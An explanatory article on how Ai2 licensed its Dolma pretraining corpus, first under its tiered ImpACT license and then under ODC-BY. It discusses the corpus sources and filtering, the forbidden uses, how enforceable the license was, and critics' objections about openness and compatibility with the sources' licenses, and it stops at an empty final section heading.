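# The Licensing of Ai2's Dolma Dataset: From the ImpACT License (2023) to ODC-BY (2024)

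## What Dolma is and what a data license can control

Dolma is a collection of about three trillion tokens of English text and computer code that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published in August 2023 for training language models. Tokens are the units of text a language model processes, usually words or pieces of words. Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started it in 2014, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI promises new insights into large language models*. Ai2 first released Dolma under its own ImpACT license, with which it banned certain uses and asked users to report what they made from the data. On April 15, 2024, it switched to ODC-BY, a standard license that requires little more than credit. Other people wrote nearly all of the text in Dolma, so under either license it is not obvious what Ai2 can forbid, or to whom.

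Ai2 built Dolma to train OLMo (Open Language Model), which it announced in its May 2023 newsletter, *Our new collaborative LM initiative, toxicity in ChatGPT*. A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Ai2 still publishes its models openly. The five small models in its *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) came with training code and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

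### Why releasing the corpus was unusual

Few developers published their pretraining corpora in 2023. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney et al., 2024), the paper on a later version of Ai2's corpus, notes that the makers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed almost nothing about their data, not even its size or sources. Meta released Llama 2 for public use but described its data only vaguely. Other developers disclosed more, according to *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's model. MosaicML published the proportions of the data mixture for its MPT models but not the text, and the developers of Falcon released part of their data. The teams behind Pythia and BLOOM went furthest, releasing data, training code and checkpoints.

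Dolma was larger than most earlier open corpora and more mixed. C4 held 175 billion tokens and the Pile 387 billion. ROOTS, the corpus used to train BLOOM, held about 400 billion, of which only 30 percent were English. Soldaini and colleagues describe the first version of RedPajama, with about 1.2 trillion tokens, as Dolma's nearest predecessor.

Commercial value explains some of the secrecy. Companies increasingly treat a corpus as proprietary, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*. Legal risk probably explains some of it too. Ai2's team left out Books3, a collection of books at the center of copyright lawsuits, although LLaMA's developers had trained on it. The 2024 paper presents this omission as a disadvantage of working in the open.

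Researchers want the corpus because they cannot tell from a model alone whether it has memorized passages, whether test questions leaked into its training text, or which documents influenced a given output. But anyone who can study a corpus can also train a model on it for any purpose, and Ai2 had to decide what to do about that before it put the files online.

### What version 1.0 contained

The fullest description of the first release is its data sheet, a questionnaire on a dataset's origin, contents and risks. Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues issued it in August 2023 as *Dolma*, and counted 5.2 billion documents and 3.084 trillion tokens from six sources.

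| Source | Contents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Web pages, 2020 to 2023 | 2,415 |
| The Stack | Computer code from GitHub | 430 |
| C4 | Web pages, April 2019 | 175 |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 57 |
| Project Gutenberg | Books out of US copyright | 4.8 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | Reference articles and textbooks | 3.6 |
| Total | | 3,084 |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the published total, presumably through rounding.)

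Web pages make up about 84 percent of the tokens. They came almost entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive that has copied web pages since 2007. Ai2 used the 24 most recent snapshots, roughly a quarter of those available, and judged that enough for a model with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Books and encyclopedia articles, whose legal status is the easiest to establish, supply less than a third of one percent of the tokens.

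### Precautions in the data itself

Ai2 tried to remove some harmful material before releasing Dolma. For the Common Crawl portion, the team trained a small classifier on a public set of comments that people had labeled for toxicity, then removed every sentence that scored above 0.4. This filter tagged 1.01 percent of the data for removal.

A second filter searched for personal information, specifically email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). It used regular expressions, which are rules for finding text that fits a set pattern. The filter masked these items on pages that had five or fewer of them and deleted pages that had six or more. It tagged 0.05 percent of the Common Crawl data for masking and 0.11 percent for removal. Ai2 ran the same rules over the code from The Stack but did not report percentages.

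These cuts are small compared with those Ai2 made for text quality. One rule, which drops lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, tagged 22.73 percent of the Common Crawl data. The amount of text removed as toxic depends heavily on the filter's threshold, as an experiment in the 2024 paper by Soldaini and colleagues shows, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that the web holds little toxic text. By version 1.6 Ai2 was using two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 1.01. With the threshold at 0.4, the filters removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the text. At 0.0004 they removed between 29.1 and 34.9 percent, and small test models trained on the remaining text generally performed better. Ai2 still kept the 0.4 threshold because the lower one would have left too few tokens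 for the planned corpus.

The personal-information filter catches only details with a recognizable form, such as email addresses, so it misses names, street addresses and accounts of someone's illness. Software that uses a trained model to find personal details would catch more, but Soldaini and colleagues rule it out in the 2024 paper as impractical for a corpus this large. They therefore warn in the data sheet that Dolma may contain personal or financial information that people had put on public web pages.

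Ai2 took two further precautions. An ethics committee, with members from inside and outside Ai2, reviewed the plans for Dolma, and the team incorporated its recommendations. Ai2 also put up a form through which people could ask it to remove documents about them, though, as was usual in similar projects, it did not seek their consent beforehand. Ai2 can remove a document from its own copy of the dataset, but not from copies others have already downloaded. The license helped modestly here because users had to sign up for it, which gave Ai2 their email addresses. According to the data sheet, Ai2 might email them about critical updates in exceptional cases.

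According to the data sheet, the license also helps protect people who appear in the data by restricting what users can do. How much it protects them depends on what legal rights Ai2 had over the files.

### Rights in the texts, rights in the collection, and contract

A license is permission to do something that the licensor could otherwise prevent. A dataset's publisher may be able to prevent a use because it owns rights in the individual texts, because it owns rights in the collection itself, or because the user has agreed to its terms.

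Ai2 could make little use of copyright in the individual texts, because someone who does not own a text cannot use copyright in it to impose conditions on others. Copyright in a web page, a paper or a program normally belongs to whoever wrote it, or to their employer or publisher. Some of those owners had already given the public permission to reuse their work, and the Gutenberg books are in the public domain in the United States. The status of the web pages is less clear. Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that large web crawls may contain copyrighted material, and that no tool can reliably identify it at this scale. They also describe the law on training models with such material as largely unsettled.

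United States copyright can protect a compilation separately from its contents, but only for originality in how the compiler selected or arranged them. The Supreme Court set that limit in 1991 in *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service*, a dispute over a telephone directory, and held that hard work alone earns no protection. European Union law also protects substantial investment in a database, but generally only for makers based in the Union, so Ai2, based in Seattle, could hardly rely on it. Ai2's choice of sources, dates and thresholds may well count as an original selection, but the claim looks weak because Ai2 took five of its six sources whole before filtering, and much of the filtering followed rules that other teams had already published. Any right Ai2 does have covers only the selection, so a person who copies a single article has copied nothing that belongs to Ai2.

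The ImpACT license therefore had most of its force as a contract. To download Dolma, a user went to Ai2's *Dolma* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, and filled in a form with their name, organization, location, email address and intended use. The user then ticked boxes to accept the license, to let Ai2 use the information for legal notices, and to certify that the answers were true. The site granted access automatically once the form was complete. According to the data sheet, Ai2 restricts who has access to the data, but anyone who completed the form and accepted the terms could download it.

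Ai2 can set terms by contract without owning any rights in the text. The user makes a promise in exchange for the files, and that promise can cover conduct outside copyright, such as using the data for military surveillance. But the promise ordinarily binds only the person who made it.

Suppose a laboratory downloads Dolma, accepts the terms, and then posts a copy on a public server in breach of them. A company finds the copy there and trains a model on it. Ai2 has a claim against the laboratory. Against the company its position is much weaker:

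- Copyright in the individual texts does bind the company, since copyright holds against everyone. But it belongs to the authors, who may or may not care about Ai2's list of forbidden uses and have no standing to enforce it.
- Any right in the collection binds the company too, and this one would be Ai2's own. Its strength is doubtful for the reasons above.
- The contract binds the company only if the company has somehow accepted it.

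Ai2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), the version for the institute's most sensitive releases, defines acceptance broadly. A person accepts the terms by clicking, or simply by accessing or using the material. American courts tend to enforce such terms only where the user had notice of them and did something that counts as agreeing. A company that saw the license posted beside the files would have some difficulty arguing that it wasn't bound, while one that found the files with no license attached would have a good defense.

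The other remedy was a chain of agreements that would bind each recipient. According to its overview of the licenses, Ai2 barred users from redistributing Dolma unmodified and required anyone who distributed something made from it to include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next user. The chain holds only while everyone in it complies with the license, and later recipients may have obligations to their supplier rather than to Ai2.

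Someone with enough storage could also have avoided the contract, without breaching anything, by building a close equivalent of Dolma. The sources were public, and Ai2 had released the processing software under a separate license. The processing was not a great obstacle for an organization of any size. According to an estimate in the 2024 paper, the Dolma toolkit could filter the 200 terabytes of raw files in about five days on one rented machine with 192 virtual processors.

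### Timeline

The idea for the license came before the corpus, and the license went through a revision while Dolma was still under it.

- 2022: Alvaro Herrasti, an Ai2 researcher, pitches a "software license for the common good" at the institute's hackathon, as GeekWire reports.
- May 2023: Ai2 announces OLMo.
- Summer 2023: Ai2 launches the ImpACT licenses. They are the top story of its August newsletter, *OLMo's ImpACT licenses, an app to track fuel data, and more* (2023).
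- August 2023: Ai2 releases Dolma 1.0 under the ImpACT license for medium-risk artifacts. An artifact, in these licenses, is a dataset or a model.
- January 8, 2024: Version 2.0 of the ImpACT terms takes effect.
- February 1, 2024: Ai2 releases the first OLMo models, with Dolma as their training data, in *OLMo* (2024). The models and code come under Apache 2.0, a permissive software license, while Dolma stays under ImpACT, as the newsletter Interconnects notes at the time.
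- April 15, 2024: Ai2 moves Dolma to ODC-BY and announces the change in *Making a switch* (2024).

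## How the ImpACT license tied permissions to risk

Ai2 wanted to publish its training data and keep some control over how people used it. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that developers often feel they must either release their work without restrictions or not release it at all. Some instead use licenses that forbid specific uses. The most common of these are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which by January 2024 covered about 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face, 24 percent of those with a license. Developers had mostly applied such licenses to models, but Ai2 also applied the idea to data and added tiers of risk.

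### Ai2's reasons

Ai2 (2023) argued in its August newsletter that laws could help prevent harmful uses of AI but would take time to establish, and that institutions needed something to do in the meantime. The White House had just secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, with few details about how they would carry them out, as GeekWire noted. The delay is a good reason to act early, but it doesn't show that a license can do what a law does, since a regulator can fine people who never agreed to anything and a licensor mostly can't reach them.

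Ai2 also held that the harm an artifact can do depends on its contents and uses, and hardly at all on whether it is a dataset or a model. GeekWire gave the example of two datasets, one of public data and one of health data. A license written for datasets in general might treat them alike, although the health data could do far more damage if misused. Alvaro Herrasti had proposed the original idea of a license for the common good. Jennifer Dumas, Ai2's general counsel and the project's leader, said the team then "sort of flipped" its approach to licensing. It wrote one license for each level of risk, and the level Ai2 assigned to an artifact would determine a user's rights.

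The health example works well for deciding who should hold a sensitive dataset, but less well for a general corpus like Dolma, where much of the danger comes from what people later build with it.

The last argument for the ImpACT licenses was that people who built on Ai2's work would have to disclose what they had made and what it was for. Outsiders could then look for violations, and Ai2 would not have to police every user alone. Jesse Dodge, a research scientist who worked with the legal team, wanted Ai2 to be as open as possible and complained that companies benefited from published research without sharing their own advances.

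Relying on users' own reports seems to be the weakest step. Someone who plans a forbidden use is unlikely to report it honestly, and an outsider usually can't tell from a finished model which corpus its developer used. In 2025, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* still argued that the field lacked adequate tools for tracking whether people adopt and obey clauses that restrict use.

### The three tiers

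Ai2 set out the tiers in its overview of the licenses.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make and use derivatives | Yes | Yes | Yes, internally |
| Pass on the artifact unchanged | Yes, with conditions | No | No |
| Pass on derivatives | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with conditions | No |
| File a Derivative Impact Report before release | Yes | Yes | Not applicable |

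A derivative is something made from an artifact, such as a filtered dataset. Anyone who shares an artifact or derivative must, among other conditions, credit Ai2 and bind the next user to Ai2's list of forbidden uses.

Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) and its high-risk counterpart contain the same list of prohibited uses, so a higher risk rating did not rule out any additional use. It did restrict distribution of the material, and at the high level Ai2 also kept the rights in any derivative a user made.

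Even McDuff and colleagues, who studied seven such licenses closely, misread the scheme. They wrote that the medium- and high-risk versions did not permit derivatives, when all three versions did. Dumas hoped that other organizations would adapt the license to their own values. McDuff and colleagues instead argued for standard terms with limited room for customization, because they worried that a growing number of different licenses would confuse users.

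Little is known about how Ai2 chose a tier. According to GeekWire, a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists made the assessment. Neither Ai2's overview nor its license texts contain criteria, and the medium-risk license covers any "medium risk" artifact that refers to it. In the data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues call Dolma a medium-risk artifact without giving a reason. GeekWire adds that much of the information for these assessments came from Derivative Impact Reports. Those reports can't explain Dolma's rating, because users write them about things they have made from an artifact, and none existed for Dolma before its release.

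The 2024 paper on Dolma gives some idea of what the reviewers may have considered. In it, Soldaini, Dumas and their colleagues write that a corpus can put individuals at risk by making information about them easier to find or by enabling someone to train a harmful model. The team consulted legal and ethics experts early on and made decisions about the data case by case.

The license terms also suggest why Ai2 rated Dolma medium risk, though Ai2 may have reasoned differently. A high rating would have barred outside researchers from publishing anything they derived from Dolma, which would have defeated much of the purpose of an open corpus. A low rating would have let anyone post a complete copy, and Ai2 would soon have lost track of who had one. Only the medium rating let researchers publish derived work while Ai2 remained the sole supplier of the original.

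Ai2 applied the tiers to different types of artifact, as it had intended. It put a model in the medium tier, according to an access notice on Hugging Face, and Paloma, a dataset for testing language models, in the low tier. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) planned to give a medium rating to ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had generated for everyday situations, and to handle requests for access individually. Ai2 did not handle requests for Dolma individually.

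### What a Dolma user agreed to

Version 1.0 of the medium-risk license appears in *hongxi*, a file comparison by the user maike8888 on Dolma's Hugging Face page. The first users presumably accepted this version in August 2023, since Version 2.0 of the ImpACT terms did not take effect until January 2024.

To get the files, a user only had to complete the access form, as the dataset card promised. Maginative's *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models* reported that the files were available "once approved", which suggests a review, but the process did not include one. An applicant would apparently have received the files just as quickly whatever they entered on the form, even "military surveillance".

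The form recorded users, giving Ai2 evidence that a named person had accepted the license, but it did not screen them. By accepting, users also confirmed that they were at least 18 and had authority to bind any employer they acted for.

Users could then work with Dolma internally but could not distribute it unmodified. Ai2 defined distribution as any sharing with a third party, so a researcher could not send a copy to a collaborator at another university, who had to fill in the form too.

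Publishing a derivative brought several duties:

- **Flow-down.** The user had to put the use-based restrictions, Ai2's list of forbidden uses, into whatever license or contract governed the derivative, as an enforceable provision.
- **Attribution.** The user had to state how they had changed the original, keep its existing notices, and attach a copy of the license and a credit line naming Ai2.
- **Derivative Impact Report.** Before release, the user had to complete a short public form about the derivative.

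Ai2 described the report as a lighter version of a model card, which explains a model's purpose and limits. The report would take a few minutes to complete and asked for basics such as a name, an email address and the intended use. According to GeekWire, it also asked for funding sources, energy consumption and the origin of the data. A project that produced both a dataset and a model needed two reports. Users had to post each report where anyone could read it without paying or opening an account, and update it after any material change. Ai2 planned to display the reports on its website but relied on users to fill them in honestly.

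In the data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues write that anyone who creates a derivative must report it, but the license required a report only before the derivative was released. A company that trained a model on Dolma and kept it for internal use had nothing to file, so the public would learn less about companies that kept their models private. Ai2 later relaxed the duty in the low-risk license of January 2024, which let users send Ai2 similar information in writing instead of completing the form.

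### The forbidden uses

Ai2 prohibited the use of Dolma or its derivatives for:

- military weapons, nuclear proliferation or nuclear weapons technology;
- military surveillance, including research on it;
- generating or spreading content without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote it;
- real-time remote biometric identification in public places for law enforcement;
- fully automated decisions without a human in the loop;
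- predictive justice, policing, immigration or asylum decisions, such as forecasting whether a person will commit a crime.

Ai2 also "expects" users to avoid academic dishonesty, such as handing in a model's output as their own work.

Some of these bans fit the harms they address rather loosely. The clause that Maginative reported as a ban on disinformation only required users to label machine-written text when they published it, whether the text was true or false. Read literally, the clause on automated decisions covered even an ordinary spam filter. By Version 2.0 of the low- and high-risk licenses, Ai2 allowed automated decisions if the user had taken proper care and put safeguards in place.

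The list in Version 1.0 also, surprisingly, contains no rule on personal information and no general ban on discrimination. Most of the seven licenses that McDuff and colleagues compared restrict the misuse of personal information, and almost all address discrimination. Yet in the data sheet, Soldaini and colleagues cite the license as a protection for people who appear in Dolma and describe it as prohibiting uses "that might be deemed discriminatory". The bans on predictive policing and automated decisions rule out some such uses. Users also had to obey the law, including any applicable privacy law, but Ai2 added no rule of its own against, for example, searching the corpus for one person's medical history.

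### Penalties and lawsuits

A user who seriously breached the terms had 30 days after written notice to fix the breach to Ai2's satisfaction. If they failed, Ai2 could end the license, and the user then had to delete Dolma and stop using anything made from it. If the breach involved a forbidden use, Ai2 could also post a notice naming the user as a violator.

Public naming was probably a stronger deterrent than the threat of a lawsuit, at least for a university or company that cared about its reputation. It would have done little to deter someone who had signed up under a false name, and Ai2 could use it only after finding out about a breach.

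Version 1.0 also required anyone who used or distributed a derivative in breach of the agreement to transfer their ownership of it to Ai2. The low-risk license of January 2024 has no such clause, and a user whose license has ended must give up only the derivatives that violate the use-based restrictions. Version 1.0 allowed Ai2 to revise the terms at any time and treated continued use as consent. Under the low- and high-risk Version 2.0 texts, the version a user had accepted continued to govern what they had downloaded.

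An unusual clause protected people who filed Derivative Impact Reports. If a licensee sued someone over information in that person's report, the licensee's own license ended at once. The clause was meant to encourage candor, since developers who publicly describe their training data may be giving evidence to someone who later sues them.

GeekWire overstated the clause's effect by calling it a "liability exemption". The clause affected only people who held a license, and even they could still sue. A newspaper that had never downloaded Dolma but found its articles in a derivative had no license to lose by going to court. A licensee with a strong claim could sue and accept the loss of Dolma.

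### Publishing a filtered Dolma

Suppose a university laboratory downloads Dolma, keeps only the pages about medicine, and wants to publish the result. Ai2 counted "all modifications of the Data" as derivatives, so the laboratory may publish its corpus if it files a report, posts that report publicly, writes the six bans into the corpus's license, and adds the notices. The usual open licenses would not be enough on their own because they place no limits on use.

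Only the use-based restrictions have to be passed on to later recipients. People who download the medical corpus could therefore apparently repost it without filling in Ai2's form, and Ai2's record of who holds the data would end with the laboratory.

Ai2 did not specify how much a user had to change Dolma before a copy became a derivative. Read literally, the license allowed a user to delete one document and publish the other five billion or so. Ai2 would presumably answer that the license also forbade users to circumvent its requirements, and it would probably win that argument. But a laboratory that removed, say, a tenth of the documents for good scientific reasons could not be sure whether the result counted as a derivative.

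### Publishing a model trained on Dolma

Suppose the laboratory trains a model on all of Dolma and publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but none of the text. According to Ai2's overview, the model is a derivative too. The overview's examples include a model trained on some or all of the data and an application that incorporates such a model.

The definition in the legal text is narrower. Under Version 1.0, a data derivative is either a modification of the data or a derivative work that counts as a copyrighted work under US law, and Ai2 kept that wording in the low- and high-risk texts of Version 2.0. Weights are hardly a modified dataset, so Ai2 would need the part about copyright, and the laboratory could contest it on two grounds:

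- **The weights may not be a derivative work.** In US law a derivative work recasts, transforms or adapts an existing one, as a translation does, and courts generally look for protected expression from the original. Models can reproduce some passages they have memorized. Whether that makes the weights as a whole a derivative work is unsettled.
- **The weights may not be a copyrighted work at all.** US copyright requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights automatically.

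Ai2's separate definition of model derivatives covers models that someone has modified or made to imitate another model, but the laboratory trained its model from scratch.

RAIL, the initiative behind the Responsible AI Licenses, had already noted in 2022 that its work on a license for the BLOOM model raised the question of what counts as a derivative of data, code or a model. When kaushalshetty asked on Hugging Face's forum about a model trained on a restricted dataset, one person gave the common intuition that developers can license a model independently of its training data, but added that they were not a lawyer.

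If the model is a derivative, the laboratory must file a report, credit Ai2 and bind everyone who receives the model to the six bans. Under Version 1.0, it could also lose ownership of the model for breaking the terms. If the model is not a derivative, the laboratory has none of these duties. It can publish the weights under an ordinary open license, and a military contractor can download them without agreeing to ImpACT's terms.

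Ai2 prohibited using Dolma itself for any purpose on its list, and expressly included training a model, so a laboratory that trained a military surveillance system on Dolma would breach the license under either definition. The definition matters when one organization trains a general-purpose model and others decide how to use it. Most of the listed uses would involve Dolma only in that way, if at all, because they require a working model and web text alone is of little use for them.

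Ai2 told users to rely on the legal text rather than the overview. A court might still treat the overview as evidence of what Ai2 meant. But courts tend to read unclear terms against the party that drafted them, and Ai2 drafted both documents.

Ai2 attached none of the six bans to OLMo, its own model trained on Dolma. It could do this because the license bound Dolma's users but not Ai2. As a result, from February 2024, anyone who wanted a Dolma-trained model for a banned purpose could download OLMo.

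## Objections to the ImpACT license

Some people objected to the license soon after Ai2 released Dolma, but little of what they wrote survives. According to The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*, "some critics", whom it doesn't name, thought the license had too many clauses. Most of the critics who can be identified are known only by their Hugging Face usernames. In *fix your licensing*, winddude wrote one sentence telling Ai2 to fix the license if it wanted to be honest to its motto, "AI for the Common Good". winddude gave no reason, and Ai2 had described ImpACT as a license that "serves the common good". A few posts like these can't show how common such views were among Dolma's users, but some better-known writers made similar arguments about other releases.

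### Whether Dolma was open

The critics in The Decoder's article accepted that Dolma was open but denied that it was open source, a term with a fixed meaning for software. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, maintains a definition with ten conditions that a software license must meet. Two of them rule out discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavor, as OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains. OSI was criticizing Meta's description of Llama 2, but the same argument applies to Dolma, because the ImpACT license barred its use in fields such as military surveillance and predictive policing. Ai2 also barred users from passing on unmodified copies, which conflicts with another of the ten conditions, free redistribution.

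The ImpACT license also fails to meet the Open Definition, which the Open Knowledge Foundation maintains for data and other content. That definition requires that anyone be free to use, change and share the material for any purpose. This failure matters because a definition written for software may not suit a text corpus. The Open Source Initiative itself left open whether the term "open source" could apply to a language model, which combines several kinds of resource.

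Ai2 had its own definition of openness. In the 2024 Dolma paper, Soldaini and colleagues take it to mean sharing the data and documenting how the team made it, with reasons for its decisions and open-source code that lets others repeat the work. By that standard, Dolma was far more open than Llama 2, whose users could not see the training data. However, the definition does not cover what people may do with the data, which was the critics' complaint.

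Soldaini and colleagues defend the restrictions by arguing that any corpus made from large web crawls will contain some toxic and personal material, so developers should reduce the risk in several ways, including through licenses and access controls. They also accept some loss of reproducibility where individuals might otherwise come to significant harm. These are reasons to restrict Dolma, but they don't make a restricted corpus open in the critics' sense. Ai2 may not have needed to show that Dolma was open in that sense, because in the paper and on the dataset's page it used "open source" for its processing software and called Dolma an "open corpus" that it had "openly released".

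The ban on redistribution was probably a greater obstacle for researchers than the six forbidden uses, since few academics want to build military surveillance systems. Many do want to deposit the exact data behind a published result, but with Dolma they had to rely on Ai2 to keep supplying it. If Ai2 had withdrawn a version, nobody else could have provided a copy without breaking the terms.

The restrictions also made OLMo hard to classify. Nathan Lambert, an Ai2 researcher, wrote in Interconnects in February 2024 that the model was close to open source, "but that's an ongoing debate". In March, his *The koan of an open-source LLM*, also in Interconnects, proposed a category of "Openly Trained Models" for models whose data, code and weights are all available without usage restrictions. He gave OLMo as an example, although Dolma's license still forbade six uses. But he asked whether a model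 would still qualify if its developer controlled access to the training data, as Ai2 did.

### Restrictions on other people's text

In the Hugging Face thread *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*, the user hac541309 asked whether Ai2 could redistribute Wikipedia's text under ImpACT. Wikipedia's license is copyleft, so people who adapt the text must share the result on the same terms. The user also quoted Project Gutenberg's warning that some organizations wrongly claim a new copyright after adding value to a public-domain book. Most of the post is a polite request for clarity, but the thread also contains an unqualified allegation of copyright infringement, with a citation to the US law on fraudulent copyright notices. No reply from Ai2 appears in the thread.

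The allegation is weak. The cited law punishes people who, with fraudulent intent, attach a copyright notice they know to be false. It does not cover infringement. Ai2 did require users to put a notice with Ai2's name and a copyright symbol on anything they derived from Dolma and distributed. But Ai2 may own a thin copyright in its selection, and it had publicly listed the corpus's sources, which is hard to reconcile with fraud.

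A more serious question is whether ImpACT is compatible with the terms of Dolma's sources. Soldaini and colleagues list each source's terms in the data sheet, and only some of them conflict with ImpACT.

| Source | Terms of the source | Conflict with ImpACT |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Common Crawl's terms of use; authors keep their rights | No license from most authors to conflict with |
| The Stack | Various permissive code licenses | Possible, over copyright notices |
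| C4 and peS2o | ODC-BY | None, because Ai2 was the licensor |
| Project Gutenberg | No US copyright | None |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Likely |

Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, a Creative Commons license that forbids people who share the text from adding terms that limit what recipients can do with it. Ai2 barred recipients from passing Dolma on unchanged and from using it for six purposes. In the 2024 paper, Soldaini and colleagues count Wikipedia among the sources that were "already permissively licensed", which overlooks the CC BY-SA ban on added restrictions.

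Ai2 could answer that ImpACT applied only to the collection. A publisher may include a CC BY-SA article in a larger collection without putting the whole collection under CC BY-SA, and the article keeps its own license. Ai2 did something similar with Paloma, whose access notice on Hugging Face exempted listed subsets from the ImpACT license, but the data sheet for Dolma has no such exemption.

Ai2 could also rely on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. If the copying was fair, Ai2 did not need the Creative Commons license and could not have broken its terms. Soldaini and colleagues refer readers to Ai2's public position on AI and fair use. The doctrine may well cover training a model, but Ai2 also distributed the text of whole articles, which is probably harder to defend.

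hac541309 therefore seems to have had a good point, though about a very small part of Dolma. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply about a tenth of one percent of the tokens, and Ai2 could have solved the problem by exempting them.

Ai2 had published peS2o and its own copy of C4 under ODC-BY, and it broke nobody's conditions by putting them under ImpACT as well. Under the ODC-BY text in maike8888's file comparison, anyone who publicly passes on the database, alone or inside a larger one, must do so under ODC-BY and may not add restrictions, but the licensor may also release it on other terms. Offering both licenses did weaken ImpACT's conditions, since a military contractor could get essentially the same 232 billion tokens from Ai2 under ODC-BY without promising to avoid any use.

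The license could have odd results for the public-domain books that Dolma took from Project Gutenberg. A user who extracted a Victorian novel from Dolma and published it would apparently have had to attach a ban on military surveillance. However, Ai2 needed no permission to attach conditions to public-domain books, and anyone who disliked the conditions could get the books from Gutenberg.

A court might not enforce every such promise. American courts disagree about how far a contract can restrict copying that copyright law would otherwise allow. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a license on a database of telephone listings, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode a contract claim by a website that had barred visitors from copying song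 lyrics it did not own. Ai2's ban on redistribution is open to the same challenge, since copyright governs copying and distribution. The ban on military surveillance is probably less vulnerable because it has no counterpart in copyright law.

hac541309 did not mention a possible conflict over the code from The Stack. Permissive licenses let people reuse code for almost anything but normally require them to keep the copyright notice. According to the data sheet, Ai2 removed copyright statements from the tops of code files and recorded licenses and origins in separate metadata. Whether that satisfies the original licenses is debatable. Yet Ai2 required anyone who distributed a derivative of Dolma to retain every applicable notice that came with the dataset.

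Most people who wrote the web pages that Dolma took from Common Crawl had not licensed them to Ai2. In Version 1.0 of the license, Ai2 disclaimed any warranty of title or non-infringement, as publishers of open datasets routinely do. It went further by requiring users to defend and compensate it if their use of Dolma led to a third-party claim. Users therefore accepted Ai2's conditions on text it did not own, and took on some of the legal risk of claims by the text's owners.

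Developers can avoid much of this dispute by using only text that its owners have released for reuse. Ai2 later helped build such a corpus, the Common Pile, with the University of Toronto, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and others. The Decoder reported that it holds 8 terabytes from 30 sources. Version 1.6 of Dolma holds about 11.5 terabytes. Using only openly licensed text would not have removed the conflict over Wikipedia, however, because its copyleft license rules out added restrictions.

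### Combining and enforcing the restrictions

McDuff and colleagues based their call for standard terms on a study of how developers write and use restrictive licenses. They interviewed four AI researchers and developers who had released work under such licenses. They also sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses, including ImpACT, into 22 kinds of restriction, and counted the licenses on 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face. RAIL's share rose from 1 percent in September 2022 to 24 percent by January 2024. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

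Many developers were willing to accept restrictions on use, but the study did not measure whether they obeyed them. Much of the growth came from a few prominent models and their derivatives, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion accounted for a large part. This suggests that many people who modified these models kept the license label, the minimum that flow-down requires, but the count does not measure how many others dropped it. The interviews provide little evidence about why developers avoid such licenses, since all four interviewees had chosen to use one.

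The differences between licenses are easy to miss. Among the seven, only ImpACT and the license for GRID, a robotics platform, ban real-time biometric identification for law enforcement. The license for BLOOM restricts medical advice, which ImpACT does not mention. According to McDuff and colleagues, a developer who combines material under several licenses will most likely have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. A laboratory that fine-tuned BLOOM on part of Dolma and published the result might therefore have to pass on both licenses' restrictions. This is a lot to ask of small teams. One interviewee described licensing as "not our expertise", and another said people have difficulty telling two similar licenses apart.

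Copyleft material creates a worse problem. McDuff and colleagues cite the GPL, a copyleft software license that may prevent developers from adding use restrictions to a project that includes GPL code. Dolma's users could face the same conflict with data. If a researcher merged a filtered part of Dolma with a CC BY-SA dataset, ImpACT would require adding six bans to the result, while CC BY-SA would forbid adding any to the text it covered. The researcher could use the merged corpus internally but could not publish it as a single dataset without violating at least one of the licenses.

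As a remedy, McDuff and colleagues designed a tool that would generate licenses from a fixed set of core restrictions, with optional ones grouped by subject. They also suggested a scanner that would check the licenses of a project's components. Lambert made a similar proposal in Interconnects in March 2024. He wanted developers to agree on base terms and mark additions with short codes, like Creative Commons's NC for "noncommercial". He argued that this would be much easier than having each organization start from an entirely new license, as Ai2, his employer, had done for Dolma.

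Standard terms would make licenses easier to understand and combine, but they would not help a licensor find violations or bind people who never accepted the terms. Lambert wrote that users normally ignore the custom terms attached to open models. He also described a loophole in Meta's ban on using Llama 2's output to improve other models. If one person generates text with Llama 2 and posts it online, another person can train a model on it without having agreed to Meta's terms. He gave no figures on how often either happens.

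A restriction can be useful even when enforcement is weak. Companies and universities with legal departments often obey terms that nobody is likely to enforce, and a clear ban may keep them out of a project they would otherwise accept. McDuff and colleagues add that developers can account for limits of a system that a general law would miss. For example, a translation system that often gets words wrong may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents.

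This is a better argument for restricting a particular model than for restricting Dolma, since Ai2 could not know how well models trained on the dataset would work. The users most likely to obey the license, and so to spend time sorting out incompatible terms, were also probably the least likely to cause the harms Ai2 listed.

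## Why Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY and what changed

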